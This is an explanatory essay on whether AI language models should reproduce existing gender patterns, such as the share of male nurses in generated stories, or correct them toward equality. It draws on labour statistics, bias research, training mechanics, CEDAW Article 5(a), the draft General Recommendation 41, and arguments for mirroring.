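# Should AI Models Mirror Existing Social Patterns or Correct Them?

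## The choice, and the terms needed to discuss it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing and from human judgements of their answers. Both sources contain social patterns, such as who usually does which job, who appears in stories and in what role, and what people expect of women and men. Models tend to reproduce the patterns they learn from. Mirroring means building a model so that its outputs reproduce patterns or preferences observed in a population. Correcting means building it so that its outputs depart from those patterns toward a stated ideal, such as equality between the sexes. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as they should, disagree about whether a well-aligned model would mirror or correct, and about who has the standing to choose.

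Suppose a user asks a model for 100 short stories about a nurse without specifying the nurse's sex. How many of the nurses should be men? Researchers already use similar tasks; *Neutrality Bites* (2026) notes that audits of gender bias often use short stories as their test case.

### Thirteen men, or eleven, or fifty

One way to mirror is to match the share of men among real nurses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the country employed about 3.5 million registered nurses in 2025 and that 87.3% of them were women. The other 12.7% were men, which corresponds to about 13 stories in 100. For a British user, the target would be about 11 stories, since the Nursing and Midwifery Council, the UK regulator, reports that men made up 10.9% of its register on 31 March 2026 (NMC (2026) counts midwives and nursing associates along with nurses). A single batch of 100 stories is too small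 to distinguish between these targets. If a model picked each nurse's sex at random with a 12.7% chance of a man, the number of men would fall between 6 and 19 in about 95% of batches.

A model could also follow the same statistics and write no men. Most US nurses are women, so a model that chooses the most likely sex each time would write 100 women. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated images, scores an image as congruent with a stereotype when the depicted gender matches the majority in that occupation. By that test, each of the 100 stories would match the labour statistics, but the batch would have 13 fewer men than a representative sample.

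The mix of men and women in written text differs from the mix in the workforce. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the open text collection used to train the OLMo model, for sentences mentioning any of 220 occupations, and counted the male and female words in them. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Nurse was also on the list, so its female share was at most 84.8%, and a model that matched this text would make at least 15 of every 100 nurses male. The method is crude, because a sentence about a nurse treating a man adds to the male count for nurses.

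Human raters' preferences also shape models, because developers train them partly on choices between two answers. Those choices may unintentionally lean one way or the other. Thaler and colleagues found that male words outnumbered female ones in both the accepted and rejected answers in the UltraFeedback dataset, but the average imbalance was 12.8% among the accepted answers and 20.4% among the rejected. This is thin evidence about people, because another AI model supplied the ratings, and it includes no figure for nurses. Different raters, or the same raters with different instructions, could produce almost any number.

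What people say the share *ought* to be is separate from what they believe it is, though the two are easy to confuse. Psychologists have asked English speakers how male or female they take various occupations to be. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, used such ratings and found that four models of that year followed people's perceptions more closely than official job statistics. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) also compares model-written stories with two benchmarks, stereotype ratings and US labour data. These ratings measure beliefs about how things are. Someone who rates nursing as a female job may think that half of all nurses should be men, may think that the right share is whatever results when nobody is steered towards or away from the job, or may never have considered the question.

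So "mirror" has at least four meanings, and only the labour statistics give a firm figure for nurses. An even split can be defined without survey data. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) counts an occupation as equally represented when a model writes 12 stories about women and 12 about men, which would mean 50 men in a batch of 100 nurses. That is a large correction relative to nursing, but it nearly mirrors the US workforce as a whole, where women hold 47.1% of jobs and a matching batch would have 53 men. Whether a given number counts as mirroring or correcting therefore depends on the population chosen for comparison, and that choice already needs a reason.

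The model could also ask the user. For a single story this takes only a few seconds, and it lets the user, who may want a particular nurse, say so. Asking works less well when another program sends the request and no person is there to reply, or when the user answers "you choose". The model then still needs a default, meaning what it does when the user has not said what they want. One possible default is to leave the character's sex out of the story, which is feasible at least some of the time. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had a newer open model, OLMo 3, write thousands of stories about workers whose sex the prompt had stated, and 15.9% of the stories were in the first person with no gendered pronouns.

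Most users ask for one story and never see the other 99. A single story may feature a man or a woman, and neither is a mistake. The share of each exists only across many requests, so no single user can notice it, and whoever builds the model is responsible for it.

### What makes something a stereotype

The legal scholars Rebecca Cook and Simone Cusack define a stereotype as a "generalized view or preconception" of the attributes that members of a group have, or of "the roles that are or should be performed by" them. This is the definition most often used in international law. The International Commission of Jurists' *Legal Experts' Opinion on Draft GR 41 on Gender Stereotyping* (2026) recommends it to the UN committee that oversees the women's rights convention, CEDAW.

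In the nurse example, the words "are or should be" cover both the belief that nurses are women and the belief that nurses ought to be women, although evidence about one belief does not help assess the other. The definition also does not depend on accuracy, so a generalisation can be right about most members of a group and still be a stereotype.

A true group average is different from a stereotype, and holding a stereotype is different from applying one. "In 2025, 87.3% of registered nurses in the United States were women" is a true group average. Anyone can check it, and it implies nothing about a particular nurse. Holding a stereotype means having an expectation about the members of a group, for example that caring for the sick comes naturally to women. A person may hold one for a lifetime without acting on it. Applying a stereotype means treating an individual according to the generalisation,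 as when a recruiter rejects a male applicant on the assumption that men lack patience. The law deals most closely with application. The scholars and advocates who signed the International Commission of Jurists opinion want the committee to declare that applying a gender stereotype may in itself amount to discrimination under a treaty that also obliges states to work to change stereotypes.

For a model, the nearest thing to holding a stereotype is having a statistical association between words, and the model applies the stereotype when it uses that association to settle a question about an individual. Kotek and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", in which either person could be the late one. When the pronoun was female, the four models were on average 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female occupation. When names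 made the answer plain (Mary the doctor, John the nurse), each model answered correctly at least 97% of the time. The stereotype affected the answers when information was missing, as it is in the open-ended nurse story.

Fiction complicates matters because its characters are invented, so no one loses a job when the nurse in a story is yet another woman. If the stories do harm, they do it by shaping what readers expect. Counting male and female characters also captures only part of what readers encounter. *Neutrality Bites* cites Lucy and Bamman's finding that stories by GPT-3, now an old model, described feminine characters mainly by their looks and associated masculine characters with power. A batch of stories with exactly 13 male nurses, or exactly 50, could still put the men in charge and describe the women mainly by their looks.

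### Where the patterns come from

Developers build a language model in two broad phases. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting the next word. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, so given "The nurse picked up", it assigns one to "her" and another to "his". It learns these probabilities from the text; developers don't set them by hand. Developers can first influence them by choosing which text to collect, filter out, or include twice.

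The stories a model writes also depend on a setting called temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a base model gives a 12.7% chance to a male nurse, and a single word determines the nurse's gender, then at a temperature of 1 about 13 in 100 stories will have a male nurse. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared and the number falls to about 2. Near zero, there are none. A low temperature is therefore one cause of amplification, in which a pattern comes out stronger than it went in.

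Post-training then turns the base model into one that answers requests. It usually begins with examples of instructions paired with good responses. OLMo 3's developers used about 2.1 million of these pairs. Next, raters compare two answers at a time and mark the better one. Developers can train the language model directly on these comparisons, or they can first train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the raters' choices and gives any answer a score. Further training then pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers. Many developers also write principles for the model's conduct and have a model judge answers against them. A single principle, such as "vary the sex of characters when the user has not specified it", can replace thousands of ratings. After training, a developer can still add standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

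Training a model on raters' comparisons can make it far more lopsided than the raters are. In the usual mathematical treatment, training run to its ideal limit multiplies the model's original odds of giving answer A over answer B by the raters' odds of preferring A, raised to the power 1/β. Here β sets how closely training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. A common value is 0.1, which makes the power 10. Suppose raters choose the story with the male nurse 60 times in 100, all else equal. Their odds are 1.5, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. A model that began with 12.7% male nurses would end with 89%. If the raters leaned just as mildly the other way, it would end with about 0.25%. Real training stops short of this limit, and real stories differ in many respects at once.

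### Leaving the model alone

A developer can't stay out of the argument by doing nothing about the sex of nurses, because the model will still write some share of them as male, and that share depends on the corpus and temperature someone chose. Training aimed at other things may change it too. Gadhia and colleagues compared OLMo 3 at successive points in its development, using stories about workers in 15 occupations whose sex the prompt left open. Relative to the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on examples, 2.77 times after training on preference pairs, and 3.14 times after a last stage that rewards answers a computer can check. If a base model wrote 13 of every 100 nurses as male, multiplying the odds of a female character by 3.14 would reduce that to about 4.

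A fictional nurse's sex has no checkable answer, so a deliberate policy on it probably did not cause the last rise. The training examples do not explain the shift either, since female words outnumbered male ones in them by only 7.7% and most mentions of the selected occupations leaned male. The base model needed a different prompt wording from the later versions, which may account for part of the first jump, and the uncertainty ranges for the later stages overlap. The same researchers use US labour statistics as a reference point but say models need not match them. Still, a developer who had never thought about nurses would have released a model with a marked tendency.

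This does not put every developer in the same moral position. Producing a pattern by accident differs from designing one, and a developer may have good reasons to leave an accidental pattern in place, such as the cost of changing it or doubt about their right to meddle. But once a developer knows roughly how many of the 100 nurses will be men and can change that number, keeping it is a decision, even if there are good reasons for it.

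### Two questions

One question is what the model should do when the user has left the matter open. This is a normative question, meaning one about how to act, and it can't be settled with employment figures alone because they describe only how things are. The other question is who decides. Candidates include the company that trains the model, the government of the country where people use it, the public through some collective procedure, and each user separately.

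Which number is right and who should choose it are separate questions. A person may be convinced that 50 is right and still object to a private company setting it for hundreds of millions of readers. Another may prefer 13 and accept that a legislature could legitimately require something else. In much of the public argument over "biased" or "woke" AI, people treat the two questions as one and mistake an objection to who made the choice for an objection to the choice itself.

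## The treaty duty to change stereotypes

Most governments have committed to changing stereotypes about women and men by joining the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), which entered into force on 3 September 1981. *CEDAW at 45* (Ortego, 2026) counts 189 states parties, meaning countries that have ratified or joined it. These states promised to stop discriminating against women and, more unusually for governments, to change how women and men behave.

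### From a ban to a duty to act

A treaty that only banned discrimination would leave most stereotypes in place. Article 1 of CEDAW defines discrimination as a distinction, exclusion or restriction on the basis of sex whose effect or purpose is to impair women's enjoyment of their rights. Article 2(d) requires states to refrain from such discrimination and to ensure that public authorities do too. A government could comply by reforming only its own laws and public bodies.

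Article 2(f) extends the duty beyond the government's own conduct. States must take "all appropriate measures, including legislation", to modify or abolish laws, regulations, customs and practices that constitute discrimination. The inclusion of customs is important because they were not enacted by a parliament, so a parliament cannot simply repeal them.

Article 5(a) drops the requirement that a custom amount to discrimination. States must "modify the social and cultural patterns of conduct of men and women" to eliminate prejudices and practices based on the idea that one sex is inferior or superior, or on "stereotyped roles for men and women". Suppose the parents in a town suggest nursing to their daughters but never to their sons. They break no discrimination law and no official has done anything wrong, but the pattern rests on a stereotyped role, so the state has a duty to try to change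 it. The article covers stereotypes about both sexes, including the belief that men lack the patience for nursing.

The treaty's education provision addresses stereotyped ideas directly. Article 10(c) requires states to eliminate "any stereotyped concept of the roles of men and women" at every level of schooling, including through coeducation, new teaching methods and the revision of textbooks. Textbooks are the closest thing in the treaty to a language model's output, though whether the duty applies to what models write is a separate question.

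Article 5, like Article 2(f), requires states to take "all appropriate measures". The phrase leaves the choice of means to each state, so one government may reform its schools while another starts with advertising. It also requires effort rather than a particular result, since no government can guarantee what its citizens will believe in twenty years. The CEDAW Committee, the 23 independent experts who monitor the treaty, publishes interpretations of it called general recommendations. In General Recommendation 28 (2010), it took the view that a state must still be able to justify the means it picked and show whether they will have the intended effect. The word "appropriate" also limits governments, because a measure that violated another human right, such as free expression, would be hard to defend as appropriate.

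### Formal, substantive and transformative equality

These articles are easier to understand alongside the Committee's account of equality in General Recommendation 25 (2004), which deals with temporary special measures such as quotas. A hospital might promote nurses to senior posts only after ten years of unbroken full-time work.

Formal equality means treating people alike under the same rule. The hospital passes that test, since the ten-year rule is the same for everyone.

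Substantive equality means equality in people's actual opportunities and outcomes. If women interrupt their careers to raise children more often than men, fewer of them will qualify for the senior posts. The hospital might then have to count part-time years or temporarily reserve some posts for women. In 2004 the Committee held that identical treatment is not enough and that states must sometimes treat women and men differently. It also held that results matter, including whether women enjoy their rights in "fairly equal numbers with men".

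Transformative equality means changing the norms, institutions and power relations that produce the disadvantage. At the hospital, that means asking why mothers take the career break and fathers don't. The reasons may include leave that only mothers can claim and a general belief that looking after small children is women's work. In 2004 the Committee called for a "real transformation of opportunities, institutions and systems". Its *CEDAW General Recommendation No. 41 on Dismantling Gender Stereotypes* (2026) describes Article 5(a) as "central to the transformative conception of equality in the Convention".

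The three aims can conflict. Reserving posts for women increases their numbers, but colleagues may conclude that women cannot get promoted without help. A law that keeps women off night shifts for their own safety may protect some of them while reinforcing the belief that they are the weaker sex. The Committee warned states about such protective measures in the same draft. The phrase "fairly equal numbers" refers to real rights, incomes and offices, and does not set a quota for the 100 fictional nurses.

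### Three cases

Karen Vertido, the executive director of a chamber of commerce in the Philippine city of Davao, accused a man she knew through her work of raping her in 1996. The judge acquitted him in 2005, after the case had spent about eight years in the trial court. The judge doubted Vertido's account partly because she had not taken several apparent chances to escape. The judge also reasoned that a man in his sixties could not have gone through with the act if she had truly resisted.

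Vertido complained to the CEDAW Committee, which can hear complaints from individuals if their state has accepted an additional treaty, the Optional Protocol. In *Vertido v. Philippines* (2010), the Committee found that the judge had measured Vertido against a stereotype of the "ideal victim", and that the Philippines had violated Articles 2(c), 2(f) and 5(a). It took no position on whether the man was guilty. It recommended compensation, training for judges, and a legal definition of rape centred on lack of consent.

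In *R.K.B. v. Turkey* (2012) the stereotype came from a private employer. A hairdressing business dismissed R.K.B. and defended itself in court by alleging that she had improper relationships with men. The labour court held that the dismissal was unjustified but was not sex discrimination, and a higher court rejected her appeal without addressing the question of discrimination. The Committee found violations of several articles, including 5(a). The labour court had examined her morals but not those of the male employees, and had left unchallenged the idea that an affair is more serious for a woman. The Committee added that a state must not only end discrimination and improve women's actual position but also "modify and transform gender stereotypes", which private actors can perpetuate as well as officials.

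In *González and others v. Mexico* (2009), known as the Cotton Field case, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Mexico responsible for failing to protect three young women and to investigate their cases properly. The women, two of them under 18, disappeared in Ciudad Juárez in 2001, and searchers later found their bodies in a cotton field. When the families first reported them missing, officials suggested that the women had gone off with boyfriends, and lost time that might have mattered. The Court treated the officials' stereotypes as both a cause and a consequence of violence against women. Reparation usually restores victims to their earlier position, but the Court reasoned that this makes little sense if that position was one of structural discrimination, so reparation had to help change the situation.

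But the Court also ruled that it had no power to decide complaints under Article 8 of the regional treaty on violence against women, the article that contains the duty to modify social and cultural patterns. It based its decision on other provisions.

In each of these cases, someone in authority applied a stereotype to a particular woman, and she or her family suffered for it. No adjudicator in these cases condemned a state simply because a belief was widespread and the government had done too little to change it. The Committee oversees this wider duty under Article 5(a) mostly through periodic reviews, in which governments report on their efforts and the Committee questions their delegates, then publishes its concerns. This part of the duty is less tested, and any rule about AI-written stories would probably have to rest on it.

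### The same duty in other treaties

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) imposes a duty similar to CEDAW's. Under Article 8, states must combat stereotypes, prejudices and harmful practices relating to disabled people, including those based on sex and age. They must also encourage the media to portray disabled people in keeping with the treaty's purpose.

Regional treaties repeat the formula of CEDAW's Article 5(a), usually among measures against violence. In the Americas, Article 6 of the Belém do Pará Convention (1994) gives women a right to education free of stereotyped patterns of behaviour, and Article 8(b) commits states to modifying those patterns, though only "progressively". Article 12(1) of the Council of Europe's Istanbul Convention (2011) requires states to promote changes to such patterns. Turkey, the state in R.K.B.'s case, left that convention in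 2021 but remains a party to CEDAW. Africa's Maputo Protocol (2003) is the most specific about texts. Article 2(2) sets out a general duty, and Article 12(1)(b) commits states to eliminating stereotypes in textbooks, syllabuses and the media that perpetuate discrimination against women. The CEDAW Committee also cites the African Union's newer convention on ending violence against women and girls.

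The European Convention on Human Rights has no clause on stereotypes, but its court has dealt with some of them under the ban on discrimination. Konstantin Markin, a Russian serviceman raising three children, asked for the parental leave that servicewomen could take. Russia's Constitutional Court justified the difference by citing the special social role of mothers. In *Konstantin Markin v. Russia* (2012), the European judges held that a country's traditions and prevailing attitudes cannot by themselves justify treating men and women differently. This bears directly on the case for mirroring, because the judges did not accept the popularity of an expectation as a reason to enforce it. However, they were ruling on a law that denied people a benefit, which is quite different from an AI model writing a story with a female nurse.

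### General Recommendation 41

For decades the Committee dealt with stereotypes in passing. In 1987 it urged states to run education and public information programmes against prejudice, and it returned to the subject in 2004. Völkerrechtsblog's *‘Women Are Mothers’ as the Worst Stereotype of All* (2026) points out, however, that it had never published a full analysis of Article 5. At a public discussion of the planned text in February 2025, summarised by UN Geneva (2025), Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office said she could not think of a timelier topic. She described stereotypes as root causes of discrimination that people justify as tradition, culture, religion or nature.

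The Committee published a draft on 4 March 2026, received comments on it in May and June, and launched General Recommendation 41 on 23 October. According to Ortego, the adopted text recognises an organised backlash against women's rights and reinforces transformative equality. Both ideas were in the March draft. The Committee could have changed the rest of the draft before October, so its detailed wording shows what the Committee proposed but does not carry the authority of the adopted text.

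In the draft, the CEDAW Committee asked states to name stereotypes, identify how they operate, challenge and dismantle them, and provide a remedy. Naming means using research and statistics to find out which stereotypes prevail. A government might, for example, survey whether people regard nursing as women's work. Identifying means tracing the laws, institutions and services through which a stereotype takes effect, and how it leads to discrimination. For nursing, the government would look at careers advice or hospital recruitment. To challenge and dismantle the stereotype, it could reform laws, retrain staff, run public campaigns or work with communities. The courts would need to be ready to offer a remedy. A prevention policy and continuous monitoring would accompany these steps.

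The Committee acknowledged that stereotypes harm men and boys and wanted their help in dismantling them, but it described the remedy as one for women. The draft's provisions on remedies therefore leave out a man whom a hospital rejects for a nursing job because it considers nursing women's work, even though Article 5(a) plainly covers that stereotype.

The draft recommends that states audit textbooks to remove sexist language and stereotyped roles, and ban gender stereotypes by law in every school, including private ones. It also recommends that they adopt paternity leave, set measurable indicators for each part of government, and decriminalise abortion. The Committee gave little guidance on how a school or a judge would recognise a banned stereotype.

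It matters whether the duty covers all stereotypes or only harmful ones. In *R.K.B.*, the CEDAW Committee wrote of eliminating "wrongful" stereotyping, which implies that some stereotyping may not be wrongful. In the March draft, however, the Committee took the view that every gender stereotype feeds discrimination and so amounts to "a violation of women's human rights", and that even stereotypes people see as positive are harmful. For example, the belief that women are naturally caring can help a woman get a nursing job, but it can also contribute to her employer's view that she doesn't need a promotion.

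It is plausible that many such compliments cause harm, but the argument that they therefore violate the treaty is weaker. Only states can breach CEDAW, and the people who hold stereotypes are mostly private individuals, so something must connect the belief to a government's failure to act. A grandmother's opinion about nurses may contribute slightly to discrimination, but it would be odd to say that her country breaks a treaty whenever she voices it. The sentence is more useful for explaining why states should pay attention to all stereotypes than for deciding a case.

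### What the draft contained on AI and companies

In the draft, the CEDAW Committee treats AI both as a place where stereotypes occur and as something for states to regulate. It lists generative AI, computer vision, speech systems and robotics among the technologies in which stereotypes are prevalent. It states that AI systems "reproduce and reinforce sex and gender specific biases" because they rely on "human input, algorithmic design, and feedback". That is a fair, if rough, description of how developers build models, but it is thin evidence about what models do, because the Committee offers no measurements and the paragraph's only footnote refers to one of the Committee's own earlier recommendations. The Committee is also concerned that few women create AI systems and that women have more limited access to digital technology.

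Its main proposal was that states adopt and enforce a regulatory framework for AI "requiring the prevention, identification, mitigation and redress of gender bias and stereotypes". States would also write codes of conduct for AI, open a dialogue with the people who develop it, and involve women and girls in designing digital applications and monitoring their effects. One recommendation was that governments develop digital campaigns, apps and content platforms that promote equality and challenge stereotypes. The same list includes "AI boards", which the Committee did not explain.

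The duty binds governments and reaches private companies only through them. The Committee counted businesses, the media and "the artificial intelligence and digital space" among the non-state actors that promote stereotypes. It called on states to oversee and regulate them, and to require them to set up "effective self-regulatory mechanisms" to eliminate stereotypes from their services. Other measures include channels for complaints and mandatory training. A state that accepted all this would have to pass rules for AI companies. The draft does not mention freedom of expression, whereas the Istanbul Convention's article on the media and technology companies expressly preserves it.

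The draft gives a developer little guidance on the nurse stories. Mitigating bias requires a reference point for an unbiased result, and the Committee did not choose the workforce, an even split or any other. Its wish for platforms that challenge stereotypes leans towards correcting, since stories that reproduce the labour statistics would not challenge them, but that passage concerns services that governments themselves develop. For commercial models, the Committee asked for bias to be reduced and left others to define it. *CEDAW, Gender, and Digital Governance in ASEAN* (Ortego, 2026) describes the Committee as "quietly becoming a normative force" in governing digital economies. Judging by the draft, the Committee would influence AI by setting a direction for national regulators, who would still have to write the standards.

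### The dispute over the text

Commenters on the draft disagreed about basic questions, including what a stereotype is. The CEDAW Committee had defined gender stereotypes as generalised ideas, opinions or images that project "a simplified, selective, or false picture" of women's and men's lives. In an opinion published by the International Commission of Jurists, scholars and advocates preferred Cook and Cusack's definition, which applies whether or not the generalisation is accurate.

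Under the Committee's wording, a company could defend a story generator that writes mostly female nurses by arguing that the picture is true. Cook and Cusack's definition blocks that defence, but if every stereotype counts as a violation, accurate generalisations would be violations too. Separating holding a stereotype from applying one avoids this problem. The draft partly does so, since the Committee described "stereotyping" as a distinct practice of ascribing traits or roles to individuals because of their group. The scholars' proposal that applying a stereotype may in itself be discrimination would give the distinction legal consequences.

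Other supporters of the project worried about how firmly it would bind governments. The International Commission of Jurists (2026) asked the Committee to make clear that states have positive duties to eliminate stereotypes as well as duties not to use them. IWRAW Asia Pacific's *CEDAW Submission* (2026), written with seven partner organisations, raises concerns about how much discretion states would keep and whether they would implement the text meaningfully. Human Rights Watch (2026) congratulated the Committee on the draft and suggested edits to particular paragraphs.

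The sharpest disagreement was over the word "gender", which does not appear in the 1979 treaty. Alsalem (2026), the UN special rapporteur on violence against women and girls, asked the Committee to replace "gender stereotypes" throughout with "stereotyped roles for women and men" or "sexist stereotypes", and "gender equality" with "equality between women and men". She wanted the text to match Article 5. For Women Scotland (2026), a campaign group, argued that sex is a biological term for two immutable categories and that Article 1 protects women on that basis.

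The objection predates the draft. Women's Declaration International's *Submission to CEDAW Committee on CEDAW GR 41 Gender Stereotypes* (2024), on behalf of 541 organisations and nearly 39,000 individual signatories, calls for a return to "sex stereotypes" as the Convention's own language. The treaty does refer to sex, but its phrase is "stereotyped roles for men and women". Women's Platform for Action's *Stereotypes* makes a complaint about drafting that someone could accept without agreeing with the politics. The Committee has sometimes defined gender as the social meaning given to biological differences and sometimes used the word as a synonym for sex, and it has introduced phrases such as "gender perspective" without defining them.

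In General Recommendation 28, the Committee distinguished sex, meaning biological differences, from gender, meaning the roles and identities that societies construct around them, and read the treaty as prohibiting discrimination on both grounds. A stereotype about who should be a nurse concerns a social role, so "gender stereotype" is a natural name for it. Alsalem relies on the same General Recommendation because it clearly distinguishes the two terms, but the two sides draw opposite conclusions from it about which words to use.

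The dispute over vocabulary reflects a disagreement about whom the treaty protects. The Committee's March draft included transgender women among the women who suffer from stereotypes, and a text limited to biological sex would give less support for including them. Those who want the original wording argue that 189 states agreed to protect women as a sex, and that a committee of experts has no mandate to expand the category. The Committee regards the treaty as a living instrument whose meaning develops with circumstances, and it has already interpreted the treaty to cover violence against women, which the text does not mention. The outcome changes very little for the nurse stories, because both vocabularies cover the assumption that nurses are women, but it would matter more for stories about transgender characters.

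Ortego still refers to the adopted text as one on gender stereotypes, so the objection to the name seems to have failed. But she thinks the Committee has been inconsistent in opposing the backlash against women's rights. In her account, it confronted the backlash in countries such as Afghanistan and Argentina, while some of its own practice since 2022 echoed the backlash's language.

### How far the duty binds

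CEDAW binds states, so a company cannot violate it and a user cannot invoke it against a chatbot. Article 2(e) requires each state party to take appropriate measures against discrimination by "any person, organization or enterprise", and a state that does nothing can be at fault. Whether a national court will apply the treaty directly depends on that country's constitution.

General recommendations are authoritative, because the states created the Committee to monitor their compliance, but unlike the treaty, they are not binding. In 2010 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said that it gives great weight to the interpretations of the Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty. But in 2021, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, it considered the interpretation of the UN's committee on racial discrimination and adopted a different one. A government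 that disagrees with General Recommendation 41 can therefore argue that the Committee has misread Article 5, though it will have to give reasons at its next review.

Many states also joined CEDAW with reservations, which are statements excluding or qualifying parts of a treaty. Some address Article 5(a) directly. India said it would apply the article in keeping with its policy of not interfering in any community's personal affairs without that community's initiative and consent. Qatar declared that changing social patterns must not mean encouraging women to abandon their role as mothers. Niger stated that it could not immediately apply Article 5(a) and several other provisions because they conflict with customs that change only with time and that no act of authority can abolish. Whatever one thinks of those customs, Niger raised a serious point about what governments are able to do. Article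 28 forbids reservations incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states have objected to some reservations on that ground, but the Committee has no power to strike them out.

The United States signed CEDAW in 1980 but has never ratified it. The Senate's foreign relations committee voted in favour of ratification in 1994 and 2002, but the full Senate has not voted on it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are therefore based in a country that has no duty under Article 5(a), but people use their models in many countries that do. If the duty extends to AI at all, the governments of those countries owe it to their own populations wherever the developer is based.

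## The case for mirroring existing patterns

A developer with no duty under CEDAW may reasonably ask why a model should depart from existing social patterns. The arguments for mirroring them concern accuracy, respect for users, humility about norms, and the needs of researchers. A person can accept one and reject the others, and the arguments don't all support the same kind of mirroring.

### Matching a population

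Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give mirroring an exact definition under the name "distributional pluralism". A model has this property with respect to a group of people if, for any prompt, it is as likely to give each response as the group is. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) writes the condition as a formula, in which x is the prompt and y is a possible answer:

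P_model(y | x) ≈ P_population(y | x)

If 30% of a population would answer no to a question, the model should answer no about 30% of the time.

To say how close a match is, researchers need a measure of distance. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares models' survey answers with people's, uses the total variation distance among others. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

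TV = ½ Σ |P_model(y) − P_population(y)|

Suppose 50% of people agree that more men should become nurses, 30% are neutral and 20% disagree. A model asked the same question many times agrees 70% of the time, is neutral 30% of the time and never disagrees. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, and half their sum, 0.20, is the distance between the two distributions. A distance of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) explains this distance as the smallest share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. Here, a fifth of the model's answers would have to move from "agree" to "disagree".

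The measure ignores how far answers move. A second model that agrees 70% of the time, is neutral 10% and disagrees 20% also scores 0.20, although it has only shifted neutral answers to agreement and left the share of disagreement unchanged. For ordered answers, researchers often prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps the answers move. In the normalised version that *ChronoCulture* (2026) uses, the first model scores 0.20 and the second 0.10.

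Neither measure accounts for which mismatches matter. A model that writes no male nurses is 0.127 away from the US nursing workforce by total variation, while a model that makes half its nurses men is 0.373 away. By this measure the even split is about three times as far from the workforce, even though the other model leaves out a group of nearly half a million working men.

### Accuracy

A seventeen-year-old boy considering nursing might ask a model what the job is like for men. He needs to know that he will probably be one of only a few men on his course. If the model tells him that men and women enter nursing in equal numbers, because its developer considered that a healthier picture, he will discover the truth in his first week, after he has relied on the false answer to make his decision. A hospital planning its changing rooms also needs the real figure. So does a campaigner who wants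 to show that schools steer boys away from nursing, because people can't fight a pattern they don't know about.

The accuracy argument also applies to fiction, though less strongly. A user who asks for a realistic story set on a hospital ward in 1970 would be badly served by one in which half the nurses are men. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Male Nurses Becoming More Commonplace, Census Bureau Reports* (2013) puts the male share of registered nurses in 1970 at 2.7%. Stories also shape people's impressions of jobs and places they have never seen, so many unrealistic stories could mislead them even if none contained a false statement. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, to set out a legal version of the accuracy argument.

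The argument from accuracy is very strong for factual questions, and few people who favour correcting would dispute it there. For stories, it depends on readers treating characters as a sample of the population, which they may do only vaguely. It also supports mirroring only the labour statistics, because a model that reproduces the text it learned from, or the answers its raters liked, can be badly wrong about who works as a nurse. Making a model accurate may therefore require changing its learned habits a good deal.

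### Respect for users

People use tools for their own purposes. Someone who asks for a retirement speech or a bedtime story wants it to suit the occasion and has not asked for help with their attitudes to gender. A developer who slips extra male nurses into stories to improve the readers is treating adults as pupils. People can usually complain about a tool they dislike or choose another, but a user who sees one story can't detect the policy. Sorensen and colleagues argue that if developers train a model so heavily towards one outlook that users can't steer it elsewhere, it is of little use to people who don't share that outlook. They favour letting users customise models within limits.

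This is a good reason to follow instructions, including ones the developer finds old-fashioned. It is a weaker reason for mirroring when the user hasn't mentioned the nurse's sex, because the user has then stated no aim for the model to serve. A defender of mirroring can reply that people leave out what they take for granted, so someone who asks for "a nurse" wants a typical one. But if the typical nurse is a woman, this reply supports writing a woman every time. The batch would then include no men, which would neither match the workforce nor seem fair.

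Respect for users can also be a reason to correct a learned pattern. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, for very short love stories about a nurse. One version of the prompt supplied the opening words "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", which suggest that the nurse is a man. Most continuations made the nurse a man, but roughly one in nine made the nurse a woman, according to the averaged judgments of three other models. Some of these stories introduced a new male character who had met the nurse through work. A developer who wanted to serve users' aims would have to weaken the model's association between nurses and women.

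### Humility

Confident reformers have been wrong about social norms before. In the early twentieth century, many educated progressives in the United States and Europe supported eugenics, which they considered enlightened. Unlike a novelist, who reaches only her own readers and is contradicted by other novelists, a developer who builds a mistaken ideal into a popular model repeats it across millions of conversations, and most users won't compare the model's answers with a rival's. The more people a model reaches, the more certain its developer should be before departing from what the population thinks and does.

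There is less evidence on scale than the argument requires. Sorensen and colleagues cite research finding that unfairness increases when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, Park (2024), a law professor at Seoul National University who is otherwise sympathetic to mirroring, accepts that widespread use of one system leaves society open to attacks that exploit shared weaknesses. He wants further evidence before extending the point to bias.

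Existing patterns contain old mistakes, and a model that mirrors them repeats those mistakes as widely as the rest. A model built in 1925 to reflect educated opinion would have endorsed eugenics. Defenders of mirroring reasonably reply that matching a population preserves its disagreements. If a fifth of people reject the prevailing view, a fifth of the model's answers do too, so a minority view that later turns out to be right keeps its share of the output. A model trained to give everyone its developer's preferred answer loses that variety.

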